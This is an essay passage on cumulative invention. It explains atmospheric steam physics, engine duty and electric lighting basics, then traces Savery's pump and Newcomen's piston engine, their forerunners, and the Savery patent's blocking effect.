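# Cumulative invention in the steam engine and the electric lamp, and what it suggests about AI

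## What cumulative invention means, and how steam and current do their work

The steam engine and the incandescent electric lamp helped create the modern industrial economy. Popular history credits the Scottish instrument maker James Watt alone with inventing the steam engine in the 1760s, and Thomas Edison alone with inventing the lamp at his New Jersey laboratory in 1879.

Watt and Edison both improved on inventions that already existed. Steam engines were at work in English mines 50 years before Watt entered the field, as the historian of technology Ferguson points out in *The Origins of the Steam Engine*. Watt's great addition was the separate condenser, a cold vessel joined to the cylinder. Steam condenses in this vessel, so the cylinder can stay hot. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Lemley (2011) traces electric lighting back to the English chemist Humphry Davy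 and shows that other people had made incandescent lamps before Edison began, though Edison's lasted longer and sold.

The steam engine and the electric lamp are both examples of cumulative invention, technical progress in which each inventor starts from devices and knowledge that others left. Researchers who study innovation mostly regard this as normal. In *Innovation*, a survey of the field, Fagerberg (2003) writes that virtually all significant innovations, including the steam engine and the airplane, first appeared as crude and unreliable versions of what people later used. Fagerberg quotes the economists Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg, who argued in 1986 that improvements made after an invention's introduction may matter far more economically than the original invention. The historian David Landes, quoted in Nuvolari's (2001) *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*,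 judged that "small anonymous gains were probably more important in the long run" than the famous inventions.

The "probably" is needed because, for most technologies, nobody recorded performance well enough to show how much each step improved it. Steam is an exception, because engineers kept figures on how much coal their engines burned.

### Four contributions behind one word

"Who invented it?" is hard to answer partly because "inventor" covers at least four contributions: having the idea, building the first working device, building the first useful one, and making the version that spreads. One person can make all four, but often several people share them.

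Having an idea is the easiest part of inventing something. Fagerberg gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who reportedly had some quite advanced ideas for a flying machine but lacked the materials, production skills and power source to build one. His flying machine would presumably not meet American patent law's traditional standard for conceiving an invention. Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's guidance for applications from before March 2013, *Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024), an inventor has "conceived" an invention only when the idea is clear enough for a skilled person to build it without extensive experimentation.

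The same guidance calls a working device a "reduction to practice". Someone has to build the device, or carry out the process, and show that it works for its intended purpose. The inventor need not understand why it works, and it need not be commercially satisfactory, so a lamp that burns out after one evening could qualify.

A device is useful if a person with the problem it addresses would choose it over what they already have. This is close to what economists mean by "innovation", the first commercialization of an idea, as opposed to its "invention". Fagerberg notes that a gap of several decades between the two is not uncommon. The gap can arise because there is no buyer yet, or because a necessary material or companion invention does not exist.

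The version that spreads may be different again. It is cheaper, more reliable, or better suited to conditions the first builder never faced, and it may contain dozens of changes by people whose names nobody wrote down.

Keeping these apart clears up some arguments. Lemley writes that William Sawyer and Albon Man, two American rivals of Edison, invented and patented the incandescent bulb. Howells and Katznelson, in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"*, answer that the Sawyer and Man lamps lasted only a few hours, while Edison's invention was the basis for a lamp that lasted a hundred times longer. Both accounts can be true of the lamps themselves. Sawyer and Man had a lamp that worked, though it wasn't the first, and Edison has a good claim to one that was useful. The remaining disagreement is about which of these achievements should be called inventing the bulb.

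The four contributions don't always follow one another in order. New users change a machine that is already spreading, and some of their changes turn out to be large. Godin (2013), in *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, traces the economists' model of a sequence from invention to diffusion to the late 1940s and early 1950s, and remarks that it has had little critical attention. The sequence is still useful for classification, and the computer scientist Narayanan applies it to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models (programs trained on text to produce text) count as inventions, products built on them, such as an AI code editor, as innovations, and people's gradual adoption of those products as diffusion. Narayanan sees a big gap between the models and the products.

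### Air pressure and condensing steam

In the early atmospheric steam engines, the weight of the air, rather than the steam, pushes the piston into a partial vacuum. The steam's main function is to create that vacuum by condensing.

At sea level, air presses on every surface with about 14.7 pounds per square inch, or roughly one kilogram per square centimetre. Nobody notices because it normally presses equally from both sides, but if the air on one side is removed, nothing balances the push from the other. The physics department at the University of California, Santa Barbara, displays a stock pot with a lid that buckled this way. Somebody probably boiled a little water in the pot and then left it to cool with the lid on. As the steam condensed, the pressure inside fell, and the air outside pushed on the 10.25-inch-wide lid with a force of about 1,200 pounds.

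Steam empties a vessel so well because it takes up so much more room than water. In the steam tables of the engineering site eFunda, a cubic metre of steam at 100 °C and ordinary pressure weighs about 0.6 kilograms, and a cubic metre of water at the same temperature about 958. The steam therefore fills some 1,600 times the volume of the boiling water it came from. Measured against cold water, which is a little denser, the ratio is nearer 1,700, and this is the figure that histories of the engine usually give. So the procedure is:

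1. Let steam into a closed cylinder until it has driven out the air.
2. Shut the steam valve.
3. Cool the steam, for instance with a jet of cold water.

The steam that filled the cylinder is now a small puddle at the bottom. If the top of the cylinder is a sliding piston, the outside air pushes it down, and a chain or rod attached to the piston can pull on something.

The vacuum is only partial, because some air always leaks in and water gives off vapour even well below boiling. According to Engineering ToolBox's *Saturated Steam*, the vapour over water at 33 °C has a negligible pressure of 0.05 bar, about a twentieth of an atmosphere, but at 80 °C it reaches nearly half an atmosphere, which greatly weakens the vacuum. Ferguson puts the effective vacuum in the first successful piston engine at about half an atmosphere, so the engine got roughly half the force that the air could in principle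 supply.

More cold water would strengthen the vacuum, but it would also chill the cylinder, and the next charge of steam would condense uselessly on the cold metal until it had warmed the cylinder again. Nuvolari identifies this alternate heating and cooling as the reason the early piston engines burned so much coal. As long as the steam condenses inside the cylinder, the designer has to compromise between a cold cylinder, which gives a strong vacuum, and a hot one, which saves coal.

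A vacuum can also raise water directly, without a piston. If you remove the air from the top of a pipe whose lower end is in a pond, water rises up the pipe. Air pressing on the pond's surface pushes the water up, although people call this suction. The water stops rising when the column in the pipe weighs as much as the atmosphere can support. NWCG's *Drafting Guidelines*, written for American wildland firefighters who pump from ponds and streams, calculate this limit. Each pound per square inch of air pressure supports 2.304 feet of water, so 14.7 pounds support 33.9 feet, or 10.3 metres. A wider pipe doesn't raise the limit, because the column gets heavier in proportion, and a stronger pump doesn't either, because no pump can do better than a perfect vacuum. Process Engineering's *Maximum suction* gives 7 or 8 metres as the realistic figure for actual pumps.

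This is a severe restriction for a mine, because suction alone cannot bring water to the surface from a shaft 50 metres deep. Either something must push the water up from below, or a long rod must work a pump near the bottom. In both arrangements, the strength of the machinery limits how high the water can be raised, and the 10-metre limit no longer applies to the whole height of the shaft.

### Duty, the measure of an engine

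Engineers compared pumping engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine raised one foot by burning one bushel of coal. An engine that lifts 100,000 pounds of water through 100 feet on one bushel has a duty of 10 million. In *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, the engineer William Pole (1844) calculates duty by multiplying the weight of water raised at each stroke by the height of the lift and the number of strokes on a mechanical counter, then dividing by the bushels burned. Pole credits Watt with introducing the method, so duties for older engines are later calculations from surviving records.

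Duty measures how much work an engine does with a given amount of coal, not how powerful the engine is, so a small engine can have a higher duty than a huge one. Owners cared about duty because coal was the largest running cost of a pumping engine.

Duty also converts into thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's heat that ends up as useful work. Burning a pound of good coal gives about 14,000 British thermal units of heat, each equivalent to 778 foot-pounds of work. An 84-pound bushel therefore contains 84 × 14,000 × 778, or about 915 million foot-pounds. An engine with a duty of 10 million foot-pounds per bushel turns 10/915 of that heat, about 1 per cent, into useful work.

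The bushel is easy to misinterpret because sources disagree about its weight. Nuvolari defines duty with a bushel of 84 pounds, but Pole, writing about Cornwall in the 1840s, says that a bushel of Welsh coal weighed about 94 pounds.

| Duty (millions) | Efficiency, 84-pound bushel | Efficiency, 94-pound bushel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 25 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 4.9% |
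| 100 | 10.9% | 9.8% |

Molesworth's *Pocketbook of Useful Formulae*, a handbook for engineers, adds a third standard, the hundredweight of 112 pounds. It gives the average Cornish engine a duty of 60 million on the 94-pound bushel. The same engine burning the same coal would have a duty of about 54 million on 84 pounds and 71 million on 112. Two sources can therefore differ by 12 per cent or more for identical engines. This matters little over the long history, in which duty rose more than tenfold, but it is enough to hide many of the small improvements along the way.

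These percentages cover the whole plant, from the coal on the grate to the water at the top of the pipe. They reflect heat lost up the chimney and friction in the pump, so a rise in duty may come from a better boiler, better pumps or a better engine. They also depend on the quality of the coal, which varied. They are best treated as accurate to about one significant figure.

### Current, resistance and two ways of making light

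Explaining electric lamps takes a different, smaller set of ideas. An electric current is a flow of charge through a conductor, measured in amperes. Voltage, in volts, measures how hard the source drives the charge. Resistance, in ohms, measures how strongly the conductor opposes the flow. Current equals voltage divided by resistance. A long wire has more resistance than a short one, a thin wire more than a thick one, and carbon much more than copper.

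Current flowing through a resistance produces heat at a rate equal to the resistance times the square of the current. In a simple loop, the same current passes through every part, so the parts with the most resistance produce the most heat. A hair-thin carbon thread connected to a battery by thick copper wires can therefore glow while the wires stay cool.

Because the power lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, the current each lamp draws matters a great deal in lighting a town. A 60-watt lamp could run at 120 volts and draw half an ampere, or at 12 volts and draw 5 amperes. If the wires leading to it have a resistance of one ohm, they waste a quarter of a watt in the first case and 25 watts in the second. Avoiding this loss takes either much more copper in the street or lamps of high resistance, which need only a small current. When lit, the 120-volt lamp has a resistance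 of 240 ohms and the 12-volt lamp 2.4 ohms.

An electric current can produce light in two ways. One is the arc lamp, which has a gap in its circuit between two carbon rods. The rods first touch to start the current, and then a person or a mechanism draws them slightly apart. The current continues across the gap through hot, electrically charged gas, and the tips of the rods become white-hot. Most of the light from a simple carbon arc comes from those tips. It is bright enough for a street or a lighthouse, but far too bright for a sitting room. The rods burn away as they shine, so something has to keep moving them to hold the gap steady.

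In an incandescent lamp, the current runs through an unbroken solid conductor, the filament, and heats it until it glows. Lemley briefly describes the lamp as a glass vacuum tube with a loop of some poor conductor inside. Its light is softer and steadier than an arc's, and the lamp can be small. A solid begins to glow dull red at a little over 500 °C, but it has to be far hotter before much of what it radiates is visible light. At such temperatures carbon burns up in air within moments and most metals melt. The glass and the vacuum keep oxygen away from the filament, but the filament still slowly evaporates, and it does so faster the hotter it runs. A brighter lamp made from the same filament therefore burns out sooner.

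## Savery's steam pump of 1698

Thomas Savery, an English inventor whose training and early life are obscure, patented the first steam engine to come into wide use in 1698, as a way to drain mines. It was a steam-powered pump with no piston. It drew water up into a vessel by condensing steam there, then let in fresh steam to push the water higher.

Savery demonstrated a small working model to the Royal Society on 14 June 1699, as the society's journal reported in *An Account of Mr. Tho Savery's Engine for Raising Water*. The fullest description is Savery's own *The Miner's Friend* (1702), a short book written to sell the machine to mine owners. It is reliable about how the pump worked but much less reliable about how well it performed.

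### One cycle of the pump

The pump had a large boiler and two copper vessels called receivers. A suction pipe led up to the receivers from the water below, and a force pipe led from them to the place of delivery. Valves allowed the water to move only upwards. Each receiver went through the same steps:

1. The attendant moved a handle to let in steam, which drove the air out through a valve into the force pipe.
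2. The attendant shut off the steam and ran cold water over the outside of the receiver. The steam inside condensed, leaving a partial vacuum.
3. The air pressing on the water below pushed it up the suction pipe until it filled the receiver.
4. The attendant let steam in again. Once its pressure exceeded the weight of the water standing in the force pipe, it drove the water up and out.

The receiver was then full of steam again, ready for step 2. One receiver filled while the other emptied, so the water came out in a steady stream. The attendant could follow the water level from outside, because the copper was hot and dry where it held steam and cold and wet where it held water. Savery employed boys of 13 or 14 to do the job and wrote that some people learned it in half an hour.

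The water level in the large boiler fell about a foot every hour and a half to two hours. To refill it without stopping, Savery added a small second boiler. The attendant lit a fire under the small boiler, and once its steam pressure exceeded that in the large boiler, the steam pushed hot water from the small boiler into the large one.

### Why it failed in mines

Savery placed his pump about 20 feet above the water, well within the 34-foot limit of suction. In a mine, the whole apparatus, including the fire, therefore had to stand near the bottom of the shaft, and steam pressure had to lift the water the rest of the way.

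Savery offered lifts of 60, 70 or 80 feet. In an 80-foot lift, suction raises the water 20 feet and steam pushes it the other 60, which takes about 26 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. In his book, Savery calls the force of the steam "in a manner infinite and unlimited" and says it could raise water 1,000 feet if anyone could make the vessels strong enough. That would take more than 400 pounds per square inch, nearly 30 times atmospheric pressure.

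The metalwork of the time could not hold anything near this pressure. The lecturer John Theophilus Desaguliers saw Savery run a pump at York Buildings in London with steam "8 or 10 times stronger than common air". Ewbank's *A Descriptive and Historical Account of Hydraulic and Other Machines* reprints his account, in which he says that the steam melted common solder and blew open several joints, so Savery had to redo them all with a harder solder. The story is plausible, because steam at ten atmospheres is about 180 °C and the tin-lead mixture with the lowest melting point melts at 183 °C. In theory, such steam could have pushed water up about 300 feet.

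The boilers also had no safety valve. Ewbank says the miners refused to adopt the pump because of the danger of explosion, and Grace's Guide, an encyclopedia of British industrial history, says explosions killed people.

Savery proposed draining deep mines by stacking his pumps, each delivering to a cistern from which the next one drew. Mines already raised water in stages, with lifts of 12 to 20 feet. At 80 feet a stage, a 240-foot shaft would need three pumps, each with its own boilers and fire in a nine-foot-square room cut into the side of the shaft. If one pump stopped, water would soon collect below it. Some mines also contained explosive gas, though Savery argued that the furnace's draught would carry it away.

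The pump must also have wasted a lot of coal. In each cycle, steam entered a receiver that cold water had just filled, and some of it condensed on the metal and the water before it could push anything. Higher lifts made this worse because they needed denser, hotter steam. Savery promised to raise for eightpence as much water as the existing machinery raised for a shilling, but he gave no measured coal consumption, explaining that coals differed too much. The pump's duty therefore can't be calculated from his book. He did give the cost of hand pumping at one Cornish mine, where three pumps, each with a lift of about 18 feet, needed four men apiece in three shifts. At fourteenpence a man, the 36 men cost 42 shillings a day.

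Ferguson writes that the pump never succeeded in mines. In *The Origins of the Steam Engine*, an essay for The Roots of Progress, the historian Anton Howes judges that it probably never drained a mine.

### Where it worked, and how it kept improving

The pump worked well where the lift was small. Desaguliers reported that it raised water very well for country houses, and Ferguson says it was most successful at a height of about 30 feet, filling reservoirs for buildings and fountains. Savery had suggested a cistern on the roof, with a pipe down every staircase and a leather hose on each floor for putting out fires.

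Savery also suggested driving a mill by pumping water from a pond to the top of a waterwheel and letting it fall back into the pond. Ferguson dates the first such use to around 1750, almost half a century later, and says the reservoir stood only 15 or 20 feet above the water supply. Suction alone can raise water that far, so the pump needed hardly any steam pressure, and the weak joints and boilers no longer mattered much.

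By then mines had adopted a better engine, but engineers went on improving Savery's. In the late 1710s Desaguliers and the Dutch scientist Willem 's Gravesande made it considerably more efficient. Desaguliers used a single receiver and sprayed cold water inside it, which condensed the steam faster than cooling the outside did.

Bento de Moura of Portugal then made the pump run without an attendant. De Moura and the engineer John Smeaton explain the mechanism in *An Engine for Raising Water by Fire*, a description Smeaton gave the Royal Society in 1752. A hollow copper ball floats on the water inside the receiver. As the water rises, the ball turns an axle that passes through the receiver's wall, and a chain from the axle pulls a weighted lever upright. Once past the vertical, the lever falls to the other side, opening the steam valve and closing the cold-water valve. The steam drives the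 water out, the ball sinks, and the lever falls back and reverses both valves. A bell on the lever rings while the engine is working.

The English engineer William Blakey installed Savery engines across Europe from the 1760s to the 1780s. Ferguson explains that manufacturers bought them because the more efficient engines of Thomas Newcomen and James Watt cost more to install. At least five were still working in France in 1833. Around 1870 someone in Germany reinvented the design, now called the pulsometer, and it found a new use pumping dirty water out of shallow excavations. A design that has lost its main market can still be the best choice for a buyer who has little capital and needs to raise water only a short distance.

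### Earlier devices

Savery combined two effects that other people had already used, the push of a gas heated in a closed vessel and the suction it creates as it cools. Howes finds both in an experiment by Philo of Byzantium in the 3rd century BC. Philo heated the air in a sealed container so that it pushed water up a tube, and the water returned when the air cooled. In the 1st century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a fountain that worked this way in sunlight. Hero's better-known device, a hollow ball that spun as steam escaped from it, has less to do with Savery's pump.

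Hero's writings became widely read in the 16th century, when Italian printers issued several translations. By 1606 the Spanish military engineer Jerónimo de Ayanz had invented a steam pump for mines. Mine water ran into one of two vessels by gravity, and steam from a boiler pushed it upwards while the other vessel refilled. This is step 4 of Savery's cycle, including the alternating vessels, but Ayanz did not use cooling to draw water in.

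The French engineer Salomon de Caus used cooling in a solar fountain described in 1615. Glass lenses focused sunlight on copper vessels, heating the air inside, which expanded and forced water out through the fountain. At night the air cooled and contracted, and the vessels refilled from a cistern below.

The closest forerunner of Savery's suction stroke is a device the French Jesuit Jean François published in 1653. Steam filled a raised vessel and drove out the air, and as the steam cooled, water rose into the vessel from below. François proposed using it to supply kitchens with water. Howes thinks the gunmaker Kaspar Kalthoff had tried something very similar, on a much larger scale, near London in the late 1630s, but the details of his machine are lost.

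| Device | Heating pushes water up | Cooling draws water up | Working gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero's fountain, 1st century | Yes | Yes | Air |
| Ayanz's mine pump, 1606 | Yes | No | Steam |
| De Caus's fountain, 1615 | Yes | Yes | Air |
| François's water-raiser, 1653 | No | Yes | Steam |
| Savery's pump, 1698 | Yes | Yes | Steam |

Savery's pump used steam for both strokes, and cold water made the cycle quick enough for continuous pumping. It is uncertain how much of this Savery took from others. Ferguson thinks the relevant designs, including de Caus's, were probably well known in Savery's circle. Desaguliers claimed that Savery drew on the books of the Marquess of Worcester, who had worked on a steam pump in the 1650s, then bought them up and burned them to hide this. Ewbank doubts the story, since Savery would hardly have burned the evidence in front of a witness.

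### Was the science of the vacuum necessary?

Most histories trace the steam engine to 17th-century physics. In 1644 the Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli explained suction as the weight of the atmosphere pushing liquid into an empty space. Other scientists, including Christiaan Huygens and Denis Papin, tried to drive a piston with air pressure, and Newcomen built the first practical engine that did so.

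Howes doubts that this science was necessary. De Caus used cooling to raise water 29 years before Torricelli's explanation. He believed that a vacuum was impossible, and that the water rose at night because the vessels could not be empty. His fountain worked even though this theory was wrong. Savery's pump uses the same basic effect and did not draw on the experiments with pistons. Howes therefore finds it plausible that somebody could have got from Savery's pump to an engine like Newcomen's without those experiments. Howes does accept that the scientists may well have inspired the actual inventors.

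Ferguson takes the opposite view of Newcomen's engine, calling the work from Galileo to Papin an "indispensable prerequisite" to it. But Ferguson traces Savery's pump to "a wholly different line of development", so the two historians barely disagree about Savery.

Others defend the role of science more broadly. The economic historian Kitsikopoulos argues in *From Hero to Newcomen* that the modern steam engine would not have emerged without the discovery of the vacuum. Cohen (2009) says in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition* that Newcomen "could not but employ" the new knowledge of the void and of air pressure. Cohen argues that craft skill alone would not have led to the idea of a void, because the idea was unprecedented and contrary to common sense.

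De Caus's fountain is a good counterexample to Cohen's argument, since it shows that someone could exploit the effect while rejecting the idea. But it is weak evidence that people could have built a useful engine at the time, because it ran only once a day and used air. Air that cools from 80 °C to 20 °C at constant pressure shrinks by only about 17 per cent, whereas steam loses nearly all its volume when it condenses. Kalthoff's machine would be much better evidence, because it apparently used steam and came before Torricelli, but nobody knows exactly what it was.

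Savery is also a poor example of an inventor who worked without science, because he knew the new physics. He wrote that the receiver refilled through "the external pressure of the atmosphere, or what is vulgarly called suction", and elsewhere referred to the "spring of the common air", a phrase familiar from the chemist Robert Boyle's work. Earlier devices suggest, however, that the pump could have been invented without this knowledge.

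Newcomen's engine is a harder case. Newcomen had to expect that a vacuum under a large piston would produce a large force. Torricelli's theory implies this directly, because the air presses on every square inch. A pump-maker might have reached the same conclusion by noticing that suction raises water just as high in a wide pipe as in a narrow one, and so supports more weight in the wide one. But the earlier piston designs came from scientists studying the vacuum, so Ferguson is probably right about how the piston engine came about. We cannot tell from this history whether the engine could have been invented without the science.

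### A patent on raising water by fire

Savery's patent covered much more than his pump. According to the historian Edward Hughes, it was for raising water and driving mills of every kind "by the impellant force of fire". This describes a result and a source of power, so almost any steam engine of the period would fit. A patent normally lasted 14 years, but in 1699 Parliament extended Savery's by 21, to 1733.

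Savery's patent became a blocking patent, one broad enough to stop other people from using their own improvements. Newcomen's engine had a cylinder and a piston and worked quite differently, but the patent still covered it because it raised water by fire. According to *Raising Water by Fire*, a history from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, Newcomen had to go into partnership with Savery and pay for a licence. After Savery died in 1715, a syndicate took over the rights and charged mine owners for the use of Newcomen's engines.

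The charges were high. Hughes found from the letters of the owners of a colliery at Gateshead, in north-east England, that in 1715 they agreed to pay £300 a year for an engine. Two years later George Liddell, one of the partners, offered £150 a year for an engine at a second colliery, and to pay for all the materials. The syndicate's representative put the cost of that engine at about £250, not counting its house and pipes, so less than two years' rent would have covered it. By 1722 neither colliery was producing coal, and Liddell wanted to be rid of the engine suppliers.

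Hughes thinks such dealings partly explain why coal mines did not adopt the engine faster. The same letters also describe a six-month wait for a large iron cylinder and quarrels among the partners, so the patent was not the only obstacle. But the patent let the syndicate decide who could have an engine, and on what terms, until 1733.

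## Newcomen's piston engine of 1712 and Smeaton's refinements

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth in Devon, built the first steam engine that could drain a deep mine. It started work in 1712 at Dudley Castle in Staffordshire. Newcomen's engine had a piston, unlike Savery's pump, which pushed directly on the water. Scientists had been trying to drive pistons with air pressure for nearly 60 years.

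### The piston before Newcomen

The German experimenter Otto von Guericke built an air pump in about 1650, and by 1654 he was pumping the air out from under a piston so that the atmosphere pushed it down. In 1672 he reported lifting 1,200 kilograms this way, but people had to do at least as much work at the pump as the piston did in lifting the weight.

Christiaan Huygens replaced the pump with gunpowder. According to Ferguson, he sketched the idea in a letter. An explosion would drive air out of the cylinder, the remaining gas would cool, and the piston would drop. Huygens's former assistant, Denis Papin, tried this and measured the piston's pull with weights. The pull seldom exceeded 6 or 7 pounds per square inch, about half what a full vacuum would give, because so much air stayed in the cylinder.

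In 1690 Papin proposed using steam instead. He boiled a little water in the bottom of the cylinder, and the steam raised the piston. According to *All About Engines*, he then took the fire away and the piston fell, but moving the fire for every stroke was too slow and laborious. Ferguson, however, says Papin planned to cool the cylinder by throwing cold water on the outside. In both versions, one vessel served as boiler, cylinder and condenser, so it had to heat up and cool down for each stroke.

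### One stroke of the engine

Newcomen boiled the water in a separate boiler. Above it stood an upright cylinder, open at the top. A chain connected the piston to one end of a great wooden beam, which rocked on a pivot in the wall of the engine house. From the other end, long rods hung down the shaft to a pump. The engine worked like this:

1. The steam valve opens. The pump rods outweigh the piston, so they sink and pull it up, and steam at about atmospheric pressure fills the cylinder beneath it.
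2. The steam valve closes. A jet of cold water sprays into the cylinder and condenses the steam.
3. The air above the piston pushes it down. The beam tips, and its other end lifts the pump rods and the water.
4. The steam valve opens again. Once the pressure inside is back to that of the atmosphere, the used water drains out and the next stroke begins.

The rods carried the force down the shaft, so the fire and boiler could stay at the surface. The metalwork of the time was good enough because the steam did not have to push anything.

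By Ferguson's figures, the first engine produced about 6.5 horsepower. Its piston was 21 inches across, with an area of about 346 square inches. Half an atmosphere is about 7.35 pounds per square inch, so the force on the piston was about 2,550 pounds. Each six-foot stroke did about 15,300 foot-pounds of work, and 14 strokes a minute did about 214,000. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, which gives the figure of 6.5 that Ferguson rounds to six.

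The Swedish engineer Mårten Triewald knew Newcomen and built engines of this type near Newcastle. His *Short Description of the Fire- and Air-Machine at the Dannemora Mines* (1734) reports that Newcomen's first engine raised 10 gallons at each stroke from a depth of 51 yards. If a gallon weighs 10 pounds, that is 100 pounds raised 153 feet, or 15,300 foot-pounds again. The match is partly luck, since English gallons came in more than one size and some of the force went into friction. Ferguson may also have used the same record. Triewald gives 12 strokes a minute instead of 14, which would make about 5.6 horsepower.

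### Which parts were new

| Part | Nearest earlier device | What Newcomen did |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler | Brewer's kettle; Savery's boiler | Borrowed it |
| Cylinder and piston | Papin's cylinder | Adapted them |
| Beam | A horse-driven pump in London | Adapted it |
| Arch head | A pump in a book of 1696 | Adapted it |
| Steam valve | The valve on Savery's later engines | Borrowed it |
| Self-acting valve gear | None known on an engine | Invented it |
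| Water injected into the cylinder | None known with a piston | Invented it, perhaps after an accident |

Newcomen could borrow the boiler because he needed so little pressure. Ferguson says Newcomen's safety valve opened at about 1.5 pounds per square inch above the atmosphere. But according to Triewald, Newcomen and his partner John Calley thought a boiler made steam in proportion to the water in it, when what matters is the area the fire heats. The boiler at Dudley Castle was therefore taller than it was wide. *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen* (Rolt and Allen, 1977) estimates that it held about 680 gallons. When Nicholas Ridley, a colliery owner, asked for a 33-inch cylinder, the inventors refused because their boiler could hardly supply a 28-inch one, but Triewald offered to build the larger one.

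The cylinder was brass, and workers had to smooth the inside by hand because no machine could bore it. Newcomen sealed the gap around the piston with a leather disc turned up at the edge, and kept a layer of water on top. According to Desaguliers, the upturned part soon wore off, and Newcomen was delighted to find that the remaining edge sealed well. Later builders packed the gap with soft hemp.

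The end of a rocking beam moves along an arc, but a piston rod has to move in a straight line. Newcomen solved this with arch heads, curved wooden faces fixed to each end of the beam. He hung the rods from chains that lay over these faces, so that each chain always hung straight down from the same line. The chains could only pull, but that was all this engine needed. Ferguson found one likely source in a book by Venturus Mandey and James Moxon, which has a drawing of a curved beam working a pump through the same arrangement. Newcomen made the beam straight. Ferguson also points out that few if any English mines had pumps worked by beams, so Newcomen was not simply attaching a cylinder to a machine that miners already used.

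The valve gear let the engine run by itself. A rod hung from the beam and moved up and down with it. Pegs on this rod tipped a weighted lever past its balance point, and the falling weight snapped the steam valve open or shut. Rolt and Allen call this gear entirely original, though they think the valve itself may have come from Savery. Ferguson suggests that the moving figures on medieval clocks may have given Newcomen the idea.

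The cold-water valve worked differently at first, because filling the cylinder could use up steam faster than the weak boiler made it. If the next stroke came too soon, there would be no steam to condense and the engine would stop. To prevent this, Newcomen put a float, called a buoy, on the water in the boiler, inside a vertical pipe. When the steam pressure had recovered, the buoy rose and released a catch, and a weight fell and opened the valve.

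Better boilers made the buoy unnecessary, which may explain the best-known story about the engine. Desaguliers wrote that Humphrey Potter, a boy minding an engine, added a catch that the beam opened, and raised the engine's speed from 6, 8 or 10 strokes a minute to 15 or 16. In popular versions, the boy was opening all the valves by hand and rigged up strings to save himself the work. Ferguson calls the story absurd. Rolt and Allen think there probably was such a boy, but that he did something more modest. In their account, a stronger boiler kept the buoy up all the time, so someone had to disable it and lift the catch by hand at every stroke, until the boy tied a cord from the moving rod to the catch. They admit this is conjecture, but it explains why early engravings show both a cord and a buoy.

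The faster engine pulled with less force because the cylinder had less time to cool. Rolt and Allen put the load at 9.5 pounds per square inch on the first engines and 7 on the faster ones. For a 21-inch piston with a six-foot stroke, 9.5 pounds per square inch at 6 strokes a minute gives 3.6 horsepower, and 7 at 12 strokes gives 5.3. A better boiler and a piece of cord could have raised the engine's power by almost half.

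Another fault, which enginemen called wind-logging, took some time to diagnose. Steam carries a little air, which does not condense, and this air built up in the cylinder until the vacuum failed and the engine stopped. Newcomen fixed the problem with a small one-way outlet through which the incoming steam blew out the air.

### The accidental leak

Papin's and Newcomen's early cylinders were cooled from the outside, which Ferguson says would have limited an engine to three or four strokes a minute. Spraying water inside the cylinder allowed 12 or 14.

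<br>

According to Triewald, Newcomen discovered this by accident. After ten years of work, he was trying a model whose cylinder stood in a lead case full of cold water. The steam melted the tin solder that covered a flaw in the cylinder, cold water rushed in, and the steam condensed at once. The piston came down so hard that it broke its chain and smashed the bottom of the cylinder and the lid of the boiler. Triewald thought God had arranged the accident, since the inventors were "ignorant folk" without a university certificate.

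The details are doubtful. Triewald did not see the accident, because he came to England only in 1716, and he published the story five years after Newcomen's death. He was also vain. Rhys Jenkins, who introduced the English translation of his book, notes that Triewald claimed to understand the engine better than its inventors as soon as he saw it, yet believed that steam was moist air with a skin of water around each particle. The solder is also unlikely to have melted. If the model used steam at about the same pressure as the finished engine, the steam was little hotter than 100 °C, too cool to melt ordinary tin-lead solder. The repair could have cracked instead.

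*The Newcomen Engine*, a technical history, quotes a different version that circulated in England. In it, Newcomen was surprised to see the engine make several quick strokes, and then found a hole in the piston that was letting cold water through. This is easier to believe, because there was always water on top of the piston. In both stories cold water leaked into the cylinder by accident, and that is probably true, though the stories may not be independent, since Triewald knew Desaguliers and others in the same circle.

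Even after the leak, Newcomen still had to design the engine. As Ferguson says, he had to work out from the wreckage why the piston had moved so violently. He then had to produce the effect on purpose, at the right moment in every stroke, and get the water out again.

### What Newcomen knew

Newcomen left no account of where he got his ideas, but his trade as an ironmonger explains some of what he could do. IMechE compares an ironmonger of the time to a blacksmith, and Ferguson adds that he might have had a foundry and a lathe and would usually have employed metalworkers. Triewald says Newcomen sold iron tools to tin mines, where he saw how much it cost to raise water with horses.

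Ferguson assumes that Newcomen knew at least what Papin had published. This is reasonable, because Papin's design came out in 1690 and again in 1695, and Newcomen's early models resembled it. But no letter or book connects the two men.

Sources disagree about whether Newcomen knew of Savery's work when he began. Some say he had worked for Savery, while Triewald says he started "without any knowledge whatever" of Savery's ideas. Their engines had similar boilers and valves, but Newcomen could have adopted these after Savery's patent forced the two men into partnership, which by Triewald's account happened before the engine of 1712. Newcomen may well have known nothing of Savery's work when he started, about ten years earlier, but it is hard to believe that he stayed ignorant for long, since he was visiting mines while Savery was advertising a steam pump to their owners.

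Triewald says Newcomen did not understand that atmospheric pressure drove the piston, and cites Isaac Newton, who reportedly complained that the inventors always attributed the power to the steam. But Desaguliers recorded a rule Newcomen used to calculate an engine's load, which suggests that he did understand. Newcomen squared the piston's diameter in inches. The last digit of the result, with a zero after it, gave pounds, and the digits before it gave hundredweights of 112 pounds. For a 21-inch piston, the square is 441, which gives 44 hundredweight and 10 pounds, or 4,938 pounds. Newcomen then subtracted between a quarter and a third for friction and accidents.

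Before that deduction, the rule gives 14.3 pounds per square inch, which is almost exactly atmospheric pressure. Newcomen could not have found this number by loading his engines, because they never pulled that hard. If Desaguliers reported the rule correctly, Newcomen or someone advising him knew the weight of the air from the science of the barometer. The rule may date from after 1712, though, so it does not prove that he knew this when he started.

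### "A combination of known parts"

Henry Dickinson, who wrote a standard history of the steam engine, called Newcomen's work the "first and greatest step" towards the modern engine. But he also wrote that Newcomen's engine was "little more than a combination of known parts".

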